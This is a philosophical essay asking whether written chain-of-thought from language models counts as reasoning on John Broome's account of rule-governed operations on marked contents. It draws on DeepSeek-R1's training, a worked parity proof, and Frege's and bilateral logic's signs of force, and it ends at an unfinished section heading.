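# Does written chain-of-thought count as reasoning on John Broome's account?

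## Chain-of-thought and the question of what its sentences are

Chain-of-thought is the text that a large language model writes, step by step, before it gives an answer. On a maths problem it looks like a student's scrap paper, with assumptions, calculations, second thoughts and plans. Developers call this reasoning, and they call the models that do a lot of it reasoning models. Philosophers have long disagreed about what reasoning is. John Broome, a British philosopher, holds that to reason is to operate, following a rule, on "marked contents", which are propositions taken together with the reasoner's attitude to them, such as belief or intention. If he is right, somebody has to believe, suppose or intend what the sentences express, so well-ordered sentences alone are not enough. Nobody seems to have published a direct application of Broome's account to chain-of-thought, so conclusions about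 language models drawn from it extend his view and are not his own claims.

### How a model writes a trace

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes its basic operation as computing a probability for each possible next token given all the tokens before it: P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). The software picks one token using those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model's context is all the text it is given at each step, including the user's question and the model's own earlier output.

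A model asked whether some number n is even might give a high probability to "Suppose" as its first word, a lower one to "Let", and a lower one still to "Yes". If it draws "Suppose", that word joins the context and affects the next set of probabilities. A few draws later, the model has written "n is odd", and in ordinary generation it cannot delete those words. It can only add more text, such as "wait, that's wrong".

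A language model runs the same function each time it produces a token. Højer (2025) gives an example in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*: if "sat" is the most probable word after "The cat", and the software always takes the most probable word, then the prompts "The cat" and "The cat sat" end in the same text. With random sampling, the same model given the same question might produce a proof by contradiction in one run and a handful of worked examples in the next. Developers often do sample. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on the reasoning model of that name, that always taking the most probable token made long answers more repetitive. It therefore tested its models at a temperature of 0.6 (temperature controls how often less probable tokens get picked).

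Only tokens need to pass from one step of this loop to the next. To produce each token, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations, which in practice the software stores to save time. But the activations depend only on the text so far, so a fresh copy of the model given the same text would compute the same ones. A student who writes "n is odd" on scrap paper can return from a phone call and remember that she was only supposing it, even if she never wrote "suppose". The model has no such memory apart from the text. So if it holds an attitude over several lines, such as supposing that n is odd, whatever that attitude consists in has to be recoverable from the words already written.

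### What training on checkable answers changed

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, traces early work on chain-of-thought to Wei and colleagues, who found in 2022 that large models did better on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems when a prompt led them to write intermediate steps. Other researchers then sampled many solutions to a problem, checked them against an outside signal, and trained the model further on the ones that passed. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards made this the main training loop. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of reinforcement learning as a common way to fine-tune language models.

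DeepSeek published the procedure in unusual detail. It took a base model, one that had only learned to continue text, and gave it no human-written solutions to copy. A template told the model to think first and answer afterwards, with tags around each part. For every question DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts. A rule-based checker gave an attempt 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 if it did not, plus a separate reward for correct format. Each attempt then got a score relative to its group:

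Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, then ignoring the format reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so a right attempt scores about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable. The checker does not evaluate the intermediate steps, so an attempt that reaches the right answer through bad algebra gets the same reward as one with correct algebra.

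During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became much more common after step 8,000. DeepSeek presents this as the model's own development. Perhaps it is, but DeepSeek also doubled the permitted length of an answer at about step 8,200, which left more room for second thoughts.

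Researchers disagree about what the training added. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) sets out two hypotheses, that the model internalises a search procedure and that training amplifies abilities it already had from reading human text. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) favours the second in its title. The difference matters here because human text is full of people supposing and concluding things, and a model could learn the phrasing from them whether or not it learned anything else.

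Two details of DeepSeek's training method give reason for caution about the wording of traces. First, DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the reinforcement learning data because it is hard to check automatically whether a proof is correct. So the training rewarded final answers, never the validity of any proof in the trace. Second, R1-Zero tended to write "we" or to avoid the first person. For the released model, DeepSeek had annotators and another language model rewrite traces in a first-person conversational style, because users liked it, and trained on the result. DeepSeek warns in its report that these vivid patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". The "I" in a sentence beginning "I'll check" may therefore result from a product decision.

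It is also unclear whether the written steps help produce the answer. Chain-of-thought lets models solve problems that they cannot solve in a single pass, which is hard to explain if the text contributes nothing. Yet Millière and Buckner point to evidence that the validity of a trace can be surprisingly unrelated to whether the answer is right, and that models sometimes do better after training on nonsense traces. How much the text contributes seems to depend on the difficulty of the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could read a model's final answer from its activations well before the text gave one when the questions were easy, but the gap was much smaller on hard science questions. Some researchers object to the vocabulary itself. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports on a position paper from Subbarao Kambhampati's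 group whose title begins "Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens". Højer similarly complains that "reasoning" has come to name the format of the output.

### Content and attitude

The rest of the argument depends on the distinction between an attitude and its content. Take the proposition that Priya will be in Leeds on Friday. Priya may believe it because the ticket is in her bag. She may be undecided about going and only suppose it, to work out whether she could have dinner with her sister. Or she may intend it. Philosophers call what she believes, supposes or intends the content, and it is the same in all three cases. Believing, supposing and intending are different attitudes towards it.

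A belief, a supposition and an intention can have the same content but different effects. If the railway cancels every train to Leeds and Priya merely believed she would be there on Friday, the news gives her a reason to stop believing it. If she was supposing it, the news need not matter, since she can still work out what would happen if she were there. If she intends to go, she looks for a bus. Philosophers call a state's pattern of causes and effects its functional role, and it is one way to say what makes a belief a belief. Broome's marked contents pair a content with an attitude, so Priya's belief is ⟨Priya will be in Leeds on Friday; belief⟩ and her intention is ⟨Priya will be in Leeds on Friday; intention⟩.

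Words show attitudes imperfectly. "I'll be in Leeds on Friday" might express a prediction or a plan, and a listener usually works out which from the rest of the conversation. "Suppose I'm in Leeds on Friday" is clearer because "suppose" is a marker, something in the language that shows the attitude. The mark is the attitude itself, which on Broome's account belongs to the reasoner's mind.

### A five-line trace

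A small example will serve throughout. The prompt is: "A whole number n has an even square. Is n even?" The model writes:

1. "Suppose n is odd."
2. "Then n = 2k+1 and n² = 4k²+4k+1, which is odd."
3. "But n² is even, so n is not odd."
4. "I'll check with n = 6."
5. "36 is even, so that fits."

The mathematics is sound. If n is odd, then n = 2k+1 for some whole number k, and its square, 4k²+4k+1, is one more than an even number and therefore odd. But n² is even according to the prompt, so n must be even, and the answer is yes.

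Anyone who reads the lines as a person's working will hear different attitudes in them:

| Line | Content | Apparent standing | Marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n is odd | supposed | "Suppose" |
| 2 | n² is odd | derived under the supposition | "Then" |
| 3, first half | n² is even | accepted from the prompt | "But", at most |
| 3, second half | n is not odd | concluded | "so" |
| 4 | the writer checks the case n = 6 | intended | "I'll" |
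| 5 | 36 is even, which fits | believed | none, only a plain statement |

The contents of lines 1 and 3 contradict each other, but nobody would think the writer had changed their mind. The writer supposed that n is odd in order to refute it, and never believed it. By the end of line 3 the writer has discharged the supposition, which means ending it and keeping a conclusion that no longer depends on it. Line 2 is more awkward because its final clause, "which is odd", is grammatically a flat assertion, and only the "Suppose" one sentence earlier keeps a reader from taking it as one.

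The statement that n² is even is not quite a belief about the world either, since there is no particular n. The writer takes it from the prompt and assumes it throughout the problem, so it resembles a supposition that someone else has made.

The check with n = 6 could not have refuted the claim, because only an odd number with an even square would do that, and 6 is even. Human students also run checks that look like tests but cannot fail.

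The example is invented, and tidier than real traces. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, split traces into steps and found that one model, QwQ, averaged about 456 steps per AIME problem. But the example's kinds of line are common. The *ReasoningFlow* scheme has labels for assumptions (premises "marked as not necessarily true"), restatements of the prompt, inferences, plans, examples and conclusions. Two people labelling the same trace agreed closely (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.89, where researchers usually treat anything over 0.8 as reliable). Across 1,260 machine-labelled traces, the researchers counted 161 proofs by contradiction like the one in lines 1 to 3, and 2,514 patterns in which a model assumes one option after another to search through the cases. Plans are also frequent. *Thought Anchors* (2025) sorts the sentences of mathematical traces into eight types,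 and 15.5% of them are plan generation. One of its sample plans opens with "I'll", as line 4 does.

Agreement between readers is good evidence about the text but much poorer evidence about the model, since two people would agree just as well about the suppositions of a character in a novel. Lee and colleagues also tried to predict the links they saw between steps from a causal measure. They blocked the model's access to an earlier step and measured how much the probabilities of a later step changed. On QwQ's AIME traces, this did little better than guessing that each step depends on the ones just before it. So the structure that people find in a trace may not be the one that produces it, though a noisy measure could give the same result.

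The first of three questions raised by the example is whether the model has the attitudes that its lines seem to express. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) considers the objection that a system without beliefs or intentions cannot be said to infer anything. Millière and Buckner accept that if reasoning is the revision of attitudes and models have no attitudes, then models do not reason. The dispute is over whether models have attitudes.

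A sequence of tokens may not be able to carry the marks at all. A logic textbook contains the word "suppose" many times without supposing anything. But nobody computes the textbook's next sentence from its previous ones, whereas in a language model the word "Suppose" in line 1 helps fix the probabilities for line 2. It is not obvious whether that makes the word a mark or only a marker with unusual influence.

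For a person, lines 1 and 2 are a different kind of step from the rest, because she can follow the algebra to "n² is odd" without believing it. The model samples the tokens of line 2 in the same way as those of line 5, so any difference between deriving something under a supposition and asserting it must lie somewhere other than in the sampling.

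## Broome's account of reasoning

Most ways of coming to believe something involve no reasoning. Suppose Priya notices the sun setting behind a tree on a hilltop, and this reminds her that a building once stood there, which she had entirely forgotten. One belief has caused another, but she has not worked out from the sunset that there was a building, and the sun's position is no evidence for one. Broome (2016), in *Responses*, uses this case to show that reasoning requires more than one belief causing another.

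In *Responses*, Broome answers four critics of his 2013 book *Rationality Through Reasoning*, which sets out the theory at length. He starts from the uncontroversial claim that reasoning is a mental process in which some of a person's attitudes, the premise-attitudes, cause her to have a new one, the conclusion-attitude. The sunset example fits that description, so he has to say what else reasoning requires.

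### Operating on contents

In the main example in Broome's *Practical Reasoning and Inference*, Priya believes that if platypuses lay eggs, they are not mammals. She sees a platypus laying an egg and comes to believe that platypuses lay eggs. These two beliefs cause her to believe that platypuses are not mammals. On Broome's account, she reasons if she actually derives the content of the new belief from the contents of the other two by following a rule, in this case modus ponens: from p and (if p then q), derive q. In *Broome on Reasoning*, McHugh and Way (2015) quote the definition of reasoning from Broome's book as "a rule-governed operation on the contents of your conscious attitudes".

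People can follow a rule without being able to state it, as they do with the rules of grammar. The rule can also be a bad one. Someone who infers "platypuses lay eggs" from "platypuses are not mammals" and "if platypuses lay eggs, they are not mammals" commits a fallacy, but Broome counts this as reasoning, done incorrectly. So we can't tell whether a model was reasoning from whether the algebra in its chain-of-thought is correct.

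The conclusions somebody reaches also don't reveal which rule they follow. Priya might be using modus ponens in general, or a narrower rule that only covers platypuses. Dietrich and Staras (2022) develop Broome's theory formally in *Reasoning in attitudes*. They point out that one broad rule and a collection of narrow rules covering the same cases would lead to the same conclusions, but they think there may still be a psychological fact about which she uses. If so, we would have to look at more than a language model's output to know which rule it follows.

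### Why the contents need marks

The operation described so far takes in propositions and gives back a proposition. Broome uses an example to show that this description is incomplete. Somebody who intends to raise money for famine relief, and believes that running a sponsored marathon is the best way to do it, may reason her way to an intention to run the marathon. Suppose instead that she doesn't intend to raise the money but believes that she will, perhaps because her employer takes a donation out of everybody's pay. She would not normally conclude that she is to run a marathon. The intention and the belief have the same content, that she will raise money for famine relief, so a rule that took in only contents would have to give the same result in both cases.

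Broome therefore has the rule operate on marked contents. The accurate version of modus ponens is:

from ⟨p; belief⟩ and ⟨if p then q; belief⟩, derive ⟨q; belief⟩.

It is tempting to write a rule for intentions by changing two of the marks:

from ⟨p; intention⟩ and ⟨if p then q; belief⟩, derive ⟨q; intention⟩.

In *Replies*, Broome (2015) supposes you believe that if you visit Venice, people selling handbags will pester you. If you also believe that you will visit Venice, you can correctly conclude that they will pester you. But if you intend to visit Venice, you can't correctly reason from that to an intention to be pestered. The same rule looks sensible when "I shall buy a ticket" replaces the clause about the handbag sellers, and Broome says he once accepted it, which he now calls "a bad mistake". The propositions have the form of modus ponens in every version, so the difference must come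 from the attitudes.

His own rule for reasoning from ends to means, which appears in *Practical Reasoning and Inference*, has an extra premise:

from ⟨e; intention⟩, ⟨m is a means implied by e; belief⟩ and ⟨m is up to me; belief⟩, derive ⟨m; intention⟩.

Broome uses both phrases in special senses. "m is a means implied by e" means that if m were not so, then because of that e would not be so. "m is up to me" means that if I were not at some point to intend m, then because of that m would not be so. The handbag sellers are not a means to visiting Venice in this sense, because their absence would not prevent anyone's trip.

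Broome motivates the conditions with the example of someone who intends to go to a conference and believes she won't be there unless she registers in advance. If a secretary handles her registrations, registering is not up to her, and she doesn't need to intend to register. Or she may be getting a lift from an efficient colleague who will make sure she registers. She will then register as well as attend, but only as a side-effect of taking the lift, so again she shouldn't reason her way to intending to register.

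Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2019), in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, put this kind of reasoning into set theory. They call all the attitudes a person has at a given time her constitution, C. A rule r consists of a set of premise-attitudes P and a conclusion-attitude c. Reasoning with the rule turns C into a new constitution, C|r:

C|r = C ∪ {c} if P ⊆ C; otherwise C|r = C.

So if Priya has all the premise-attitudes, she gains the conclusion-attitude, and otherwise nothing changes. Rules of this sort only add attitudes. Priya can conclude by explicit reasoning that she ought to give up an old belief about platypuses, but that adds a belief, and some other process has to remove the old one.

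### Being conscious of a content as believed

Broome limits his account to conscious reasoning. Priya must be conscious of the contents she reasons with and, since the type of attitude affects the result, of the type of attitude she has towards them. He says that she is conscious of the proposition that platypuses lay eggs "as believed", or "in a believing way". She doesn't have to think about the fact that she believes it. Dietrich and colleagues call this kind of consciousness one of the "philosophically trickiest elements" of the theory, and *Practical Reasoning and Inference* offers little explanation of it beyond the phrases themselves.

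Broome says that unconscious reasoning probably exists, but he leaves it aside. So if language models are not conscious, they don't do the kind of reasoning he describes, though it doesn't follow that they do no reasoning at all.

Broome adds a condition that looks more damaging to the claim that written chain-of-thought is reasoning. He says the reasoner's operation is computational, but that she performs it on meanings, not on the symbols that represent them. Priya's reasoning, for example, is about platypuses. A few lines of code can turn "A" and "if A then B" into "B" by comparing strings of letters, and they work equally well when A is a meaningless sentence such as "blergs snore".

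Language models read and write only tokens, which are symbols, but that probably doesn't settle whether they can operate on propositions. Priya's brain works by passing signals between cells, and Broome obviously thinks this is compatible with her operating on propositions. It would take a further argument to show that computing over tokens is never compatible with operating on propositions. Broome states the condition in a few sentences and doesn't say there what a physical process needs in order to meet it.

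### Following a rule

Something can behave in accordance with a rule without following it. A stone falls at the rate that physics predicts, but it isn't trying to fall at the correct rate. Broome wants reasoning to be something a person does, so he needs to explain how a rule can guide her.

Broome borrows an example from Wittgenstein, in which a pupil answers "1004" to the question "1000 + 2?". The pupil may think that addition stops at 1000, take the question as an invitation to name any number, and happen to name 1004. Or she may think that arithmetic settles the answer and that the answer is 1004. Either way, something in her disposed her to say "1004". But if she thinks there is a right answer, she has a further disposition, for the answer to "seem right" to her. Broome means that she recognises that some answers are wrong, that hers might be one of them, and that it would make sense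 to check, as it would not if she had picked a number at random. A feeling may come with this recognition, but it is not what he means by "seem right".

This leaves a problem, which Wittgenstein also raised. The pupil follows the rule as she interprets it. If her interpretation is just whatever seems right to her, she can't make a mistake, and there is no rule for her to follow. Broome answers with the case of a long column of figures. Suppose the pupil adds it up ten times and gets 4,317 eight times and other totals twice. Each total seemed right when she reached it, but the other two were slips by her own standard, because her way of adding generally produces 4,317. Broome calls this general tendency her steady disposition. It can differ from what seems right to her on one occasion, so she can make mistakes. A pupil who always jumps by four after 1000 is following her own rule without error,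 though her rule isn't addition.

Paul Boghossian, one of the book's critics, objects that a disposition only makes a person behave in a certain way, and that being guided by a rule is something more. Broome replies that in a world of causes, only circumstances and dispositions can explain behaviour, and that if this seems paradoxical, so does every other action. He doesn't think that the reasoner must also believe that she ought to comply with the rule. Broome (2021), *Recent Writings on Reasoning*, a list of his papers with abstracts, summarises his argument that following a rule manifests a kind of disposition that one can interpret as an intention.

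On Broome's account, a reasoner is disposed to respond in a certain way, and the response seems right to it. The disposition is easy to test for in a language model by running it a hundred times on the same text and counting the answers. But a disposition isn't enough, since a loaded die tends to land on six and nothing seems right or wrong to a die. The model must also treat its answer as something that could be mistaken. The words "wait" and "check", which became common in DeepSeek's traces during training, are at least what one would expect from a model that does this.

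### Marks and markers

Priya may reason by talking to herself, usually silently. She says "Platypuses lay eggs", then "If platypuses lay eggs, they are not mammals", and finally "So they aren't mammals".

Broome calls this explicit reasoning, but he doesn't think conscious reasoning has to be explicit. Saying the sentences is one way for Priya to call marked contents to mind, and she reasons with those contents. The word "So" indicates that the last sentence is a conclusion.

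For sentences to call marked contents to mind, language must be able to convey the mark as well as the content. Broome's markers do this indirectly. A marker is an item in a sentence, often a grammatical mood, that indicates which speech act the speaker is performing, such as asking or commanding. When the speaker is expressing an attitude, the marker thereby indicates the attitude. In Broome's example from the poet Robert Browning, "Oh to be in England", the construction shows that Browning is expressing a desire, and the line stands for the marked content ⟨I am in England now that April is there; desire⟩. Dietrich and Staras report Broome's point, which he credits to the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, that English marks preferences with "rather", which lets a person reason: rather tea than coffee, rather coffee than cocoa, so rather tea than cocoa.

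The marker for belief is the indicative mood, the form of any plain statement. Dietrich and Staras describe belief as needing no marker, or as having a silent one, but either way readers take "36 is even" to express a belief unless the context suggests otherwise. English has no dependable marker for intention, as "I'll be in Leeds on Friday" showed.

Marks and markers can occur without each other. Priya may intend something without any words running through her head, and an actor can recite Browning's line without wishing to be in England. Broome's explicit reasoner already has her premise-attitudes, and her words bring them to mind. A language model has only the text, so its sentences would have to carry the attitudes, not just bring them to mind.

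### Marked contents and "if"

Philip Pettit, another of the critics Broome answers, thinks that reasoning depends on a belief that the premises imply the conclusion. If Priya is guided by such a belief, it can't simply be an extra premise. Otherwise she would need a further belief linking all three premises to the conclusion, then another linking all four, and she would never reach it. Lewis Carroll made the point in 1895 with a story about a tortoise. At some stage she has to stop adding premises and draw the conclusion.

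Broome allows that people who reason with beliefs do, in a way, believe that the premises imply the conclusion, but he denies that this belief is what makes the process reasoning. Human beings have two legs and can vote, he points out, but having two legs is not what gives them the vote. For reasoning with intentions, he thinks no suitable linking belief exists, and he goes through the candidates using the marathon example.

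The belief might concern the contents alone: if I raise money for famine relief, and a marathon is the best means of doing it, then I run a marathon. But the runner may well not believe this, since she may know that she doesn't always take the best means. Even if she does believe it, it could equally lead her to a prediction that she will run. Or the belief might concern the attitudes: rationality requires that if I intend this and believe that, I intend the other. Then she would need the concepts of belief, intention and rational requirement, and children reason from ends to means before they have them. The remaining possibility is to link the marked contents themselves:

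If ⟨I will raise money for famine relief; intention⟩ and ⟨a marathon is the best means; belief⟩, then ⟨I will run a marathon; intention⟩.

Broome says it is "nonsense" to use "if" to join propositions paired with attitudes. "If" joins propositions, which can be true or false, and a proposition paired with an attitude is not itself a proposition. English grammar has the same restriction. "If you shut the door, the cat will stay in" is fine, but "If shut the door!, the cat will stay in" is not, because a command can't go into an "if" clause and still be a command. "If I intend to raise money" is grammatical, but it only mentions the intention, and someone without that intention could say it.

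Philosophers call this the Frege-Geach problem, after Gottlob Frege and Peter Geach. In the platypus argument, Priya asserts the words "platypuses lay eggs" in her first sentence. The words occur again inside her second sentence, but she doesn't assert them there, and she could accept that sentence while thinking that platypuses bear live young. The words must mean the same in both places for the argument to work, so asserting or believing can't be part of what they contribute to the "if" clause. Broome's notation reflects this. In ⟨if p then q; belief⟩, the mark belongs to the whole conditional, and p and q have no marks of their own.

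If Broome is right, a rule is not a kind of belief, and having one means being disposed to move from some marked contents to another. A model that writes "by modus ponens" before a step has added words to its trace, but this is poor evidence that it is following the rule.

### When reasoning is correct

Broome thinks the obvious standard of correctness for reasoning with beliefs is nearly right: the conclusion should follow from the premises. His counterexample is Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody had proved it when he wrote, but suppose it does follow from the basic axioms of arithmetic. A person who went straight from the axioms to the conjecture would still not be reasoning correctly.

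The obvious standard isn't available for intentions, as the handbag sellers example showed. Broome tried using what he calls requirements of rationality instead. He thinks rationality requires things of people, much as the law does, but its requirements concern good order among their attitudes. One of them requires that if you intend to attend the conference, and believe that registering is a means implied by attending and is up to you now, then you intend to register. Perhaps correct reasoning is reasoning that tracks such requirements.

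Broome gave this up because of two difficulties. First, you could also satisfy the requirement by going backwards: you notice that you don't intend to register, and on that basis you drop your belief that attending depends on it, which would be absurd. Second, the requirement only applies once you believe that you must form the intention now, and reasoning takes time, so anybody who waited for it to apply would finish too late.

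Broome turned from requirements to permissions. On his account, reasoning is correct if and only if it follows a rule under which rationality permits you to base the conclusion-attitude on the premise-attitudes. For example, you may base an intention to register on an intention to attend and the right beliefs, but you may not base the loss of a belief on the lack of an intention. When you base one attitude on another, the second must cause the first in the right way, and Broome says he has no analysis of which ways count.

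Broome also admits that his theory doesn't explain very much. It comes close to saying that reasoning is correct when rationality permits it. McHugh and Way press the point by asking why the permissions run in only one direction. Broome thinks they are closely tied to the requirements, but the requirements can be satisfied in either direction. McHugh and Way propose that correct reasoning preserves correctness. Other things equal, it takes you from true beliefs to true beliefs, and from permissible intentions to further permissible intentions. They add that you must be in a position to be sensitive to the fact that it does this, which deals with the Goldbach case.

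Broome gives McHugh and Way a good reply, using an example about lunch. You may have lunch at Mario's or at Carla's, and you may turn left or right. Carla's is on the left, and you intend to eat there, so reasoning should bring you to intend to turn left. But turning right is also permissible, so a rule that only preserved permissibility could just as well lead you to Mario's. Reasoning should give you attitudes that fit each other. Broome suspects that once McHugh and Way allow for this, their view will be close to his. He concedes that the source of the permissions in his own account remains a serious gap in his book.

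Both sides of the dispute assess the relation between the attitudes at a step, and for chain-of-thought this agreement matters more than their differences. A checker like DeepSeek's compares the final answer with a reference, so it tests neither side's standard.

### Reasoning in attitudes and reasoning about them

Compare two ways of finishing the even-square problem:

n² is even, and if n were odd its square would be odd. So n is even.

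I believe that n² is even, and I believe that if n were odd its square would be odd. So I believe that n is even.

Dietrich and Staras would say that these are different activities, though the second looks like a more explicit version of the first. In the first, a person reasons *in* her attitudes, thinking about a number and coming to a new belief about it. In the second, she reasons *about* her attitudes, thinking about herself and discovering, or thinking she discovers, a belief that she has. The first conclusion can be true while the second is false, since n may be even although she doesn't yet believe it.

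In their tax example, someone who reasons "I ought to pay taxes. So, I shall pay taxes" forms an intention, whereas someone who reasons "I believe I ought to pay taxes. So, I intend to pay taxes" reports one. The report is often false, since people frequently don't intend to do what they believe they should. Anybody who could rely on the second inference would already be rational in that respect and wouldn't need the first.

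The distinction also explains how the theory can require reasoners to have attitudes without requiring them to think about those attitudes. As Dietrich and colleagues put it, a reasoner brings to mind that it is raining, not that she believes it is raining. Her belief shows up in how she has the rain in mind. So a child can reason by modus ponens without having the concept of belief.

A trace therefore doesn't need the words "I believe" to express reasoning with beliefs, and adding them doesn't help. If anything, they change the subject from n to the model's beliefs, because the marked content they stand for is ⟨I believe that n is even; belief⟩. The distinction also raises a possibility that Broome had no reason to consider. People can reason about the attitudes of others. Dietrich and Staras imagine Ann, who always intends the opposite of what she believes she ought to do, so anyone who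 knows this can work out her intentions from her beliefs. A language model that learned from human writing might be doing something similar, working out what a competent mathematician would believe next and writing it down. The text would be the same as if the model were reasoning with its own beliefs.

Dietrich and Staras remark in a footnote that sophisticated intelligent systems use artificial reasoning to form artificial attitudes, including intentions. They give no argument for this there, and much depends on what "artificial" means in "artificial attitudes".

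### Line 3 of the example

The third line of the five-line trace was "But n² is even, so n is not odd." Lines 1 and 2 have supplied the conditional that if n is odd, n² is odd. How a supposition can supply a conditional is a question of its own. Taking the conditional as given, the step would follow this rule:

from ⟨if n is odd, n² is odd; belief⟩ and ⟨n² is not odd; belief⟩, derive ⟨n is not odd; belief⟩.

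For line 3 to express a piece of reasoning as Broome describes it, the following would have to hold of the model.

1. It has the premise-attitudes. It believes the conditional, and it believes that n² is even, or at least accepts this for the purposes of the problem. The sentences show that the contents are in the text, which is less.
2. Those attitudes cause the conclusion-attitude. One could get some evidence by editing line 2 so that it ends "which is even". The contradiction would disappear, and a model that still went on to "so n is not odd" would not have been relying on it.
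3. The marks make a difference to the step. The model must treat "n² is even" as something it accepts and "n is odd" as something it has only supposed, although both are short statements about n.
4. It is conscious of the contents as believed. This applies only if the claim is that the model reasons consciously, and nothing in the wording of line 3 bears on it.
5. It operates on what the sentences mean. If somebody reworded the problem to say that n² is divisible by two, the same conclusion should follow. Success would be some evidence, though a good enough string-matcher would pass as well.
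6. It follows a rule. Its answer should be stable when somebody runs the model repeatedly from the end of line 2, and the model should treat the answer as one that could be wrong. Line 4 offers a check, but with n = 6, which could not have exposed a mistake.
7. The rule is a correct one. It is, since rationality permits anybody to base a belief that n is not odd on those two premises. This is the only item that a reader can confirm from the page, and it has no bearing on whether the step is reasoning, because Broome counts fallacies as reasoning too.

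## Whether a written sentence can show the attitude behind it

A reader of the five-line trace assumes that the writer accepts "n² is even" and only supposes "n is odd". On Broome's account, this difference is in the reasoner's mind, and words at most indicate it. Some logicians have designed signs to show the difference on the page, so their notations are a fair test of how well writing can show it.

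### Frege's judgement stroke

In *Begriffsschrift* (1879), the German logician Gottlob Frege introduced a notation for logic in which he puts the sign ⊢ in front of a sentence he judges to be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Logic* (2023), the horizontal line binds whatever follows it into a single content, and the vertical line, called the judgement stroke, marks that content as asserted. If Frege writes "Opposite magnetic poles attract one another" without the vertical line, he presents a "mere complex of ideas" without stating whether he thinks it true. He might do this so that a reader can test it by drawing conclusions from it.

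The stroke adds what philosophers call force, which makes an utterance an assertion, a supposition or a command, and is distinct from the utterance's content. Geach says in *Assertion* (1965) that ordinary English has no general sign of assertion. Even "it is true that" doesn't mark one, since anybody can write "if it is true that n is odd, then n² is odd" without asserting that n is odd. Geach does allow that readers of nonfiction can presume the author asserts a sentence that stands by itself between full stops. This presumption fails in the middle of a proof by contradiction. Line 2 of the trace stands between full stops and ends "which is odd", but the writer doesn't assert that n² is odd.

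English is better off without a built-in sign of this kind. Like the platypus argument, the trace needs words that keep their meaning whether or not anyone asserts them (Geach calls this "the Frege point"), because the claim denied in line 3 has to be the one supposed in line 1. If writing "n is odd" always counted as asserting it, line 1 would commit the writer to the claim that the proof refutes.

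Not everyone accepts that sentences start out neutral. In *Force cancellation*, Récanati (2019) defends Peter Hanks's view that to predicate something of a thing is already to assert it, and that a larger construction, such as an "if" clause, then cancels the assertion. On this view, "Suppose" would cancel the assertion in line 1 and would somehow have to cancel the one in line 2 too. A reader would still need to look outside the clause "which is odd" to find out whether anyone asserts it.

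Frege at first thought of his sign as a predicate that all judgements share, roughly "is a fact". But he later noticed that an actor on stage who says "The thought that 5 is a prime number is true" expresses a thought and asserts nothing. Heck and May, in *The Birth of Semantics*, take this to show that nobody can assert a thought just by predicating truth of it.

On van der Schaar's interpretation in *The Kantian Background of Frege's Notion of Judgement* (2024), Frege's judgement stroke belongs to the first person, and anyone who reads *Begriffsschrift* has to make its judgements for herself. The stroke is easily misread as a record of who believed what, and van der Schaar says modern readers may even be tempted to add a small letter beside it for the person who made the assertion. Something similar may happen when a mathematician reads a model's proof and accepts it line by line. The judgements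 are the mathematician's, but she could easily attribute them to the text.

### Rules that use signs of force

Frege put a sign, the judgement stroke, in front of every proposition he proved. Timothy Smiley, a British philosopher, put an asterisk in front of denied sentences and left asserted ones unmarked. He held that asserting A amounts to asking oneself "Is it the case that A?" and answering "Yes", while denying A amounts to answering "No". Lloyd Humberstone and Ian Rumfitt later gave each act its own sign, + for assertion and − for denial. The rules of inference in these "bilateral" logics apply to signed formulas. Kürbis (2023), in *Supposition*, explains and criticises them.

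Smiley's example concerns a murder. Someone asserts that if the accused was not in Berlin, he did not commit it, and denies that the accused was in Berlin. Written out step by step in Humberstone and Rumfitt's notation, the reasoning goes:

1. + If the accused was not in Berlin, he did not commit the murder.
2. − The accused was in Berlin.
3. + The accused was not in Berlin. (from 2)
4. + The accused did not commit the murder. (from 1 and 3)
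5. − The accused committed the murder. (from 4)

The signs affect what follows. If the sign in step 2 were + instead of −, nothing would follow about whether the accused was guilty. The system resembles Broome's rules for marked contents in this respect, but + and − stand for acts of asserting and denying, whereas Broome's marks are attitudes.

A sign of force has to stay outside the sentence it governs. Rumfitt points out that "Is it the case that two is not a prime number? No" makes sense, but putting that question and answer inside another question produces gibberish. He draws a rough test from this: if an expression can't go inside a larger sentence, that is evidence that it signals a speech act, as "Hullo" and "Thank you" do. By this test, "suppose" counts as a sign of force, since "If suppose n is odd, then n² is odd" isn't English, but "I'll" doesn't, since "If I'll be late anyway,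 I needn't run" is fine. So the apparent supposition in line 1 of the trace has a proper sign of force, and the apparent intention in line 4 doesn't.

Kürbis argues that bilateral logic fails because of how it treats supposition. To prove a conditional, its rules let a logician assume + A, derive + B, and conclude + (if A then B), which no longer depends on the assumption. But + A is an assertion, and nobody can suppose an assertion. "Suppose was the accused in Berlin? Yes" makes no more sense than "If suppose". One can suppose that somebody *has asserted* A, but that is a different supposition with different consequences. John Kearns tried adding two more signs, one for supposing a content true and one for supposing it false, but Kürbis doesn't think this solves the problem.

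Broome's notation seems to avoid this problem. In ⟨n is odd; supposition⟩, the supposition replaces a belief rather than containing one.

Signed formulas show that a written language can have signs of force with exact rules for using them, but not that whoever writes a sign performs the act it marks. For example, a short program could print the five steps above without anyone accusing anyone of murder.

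### The actor and the liar

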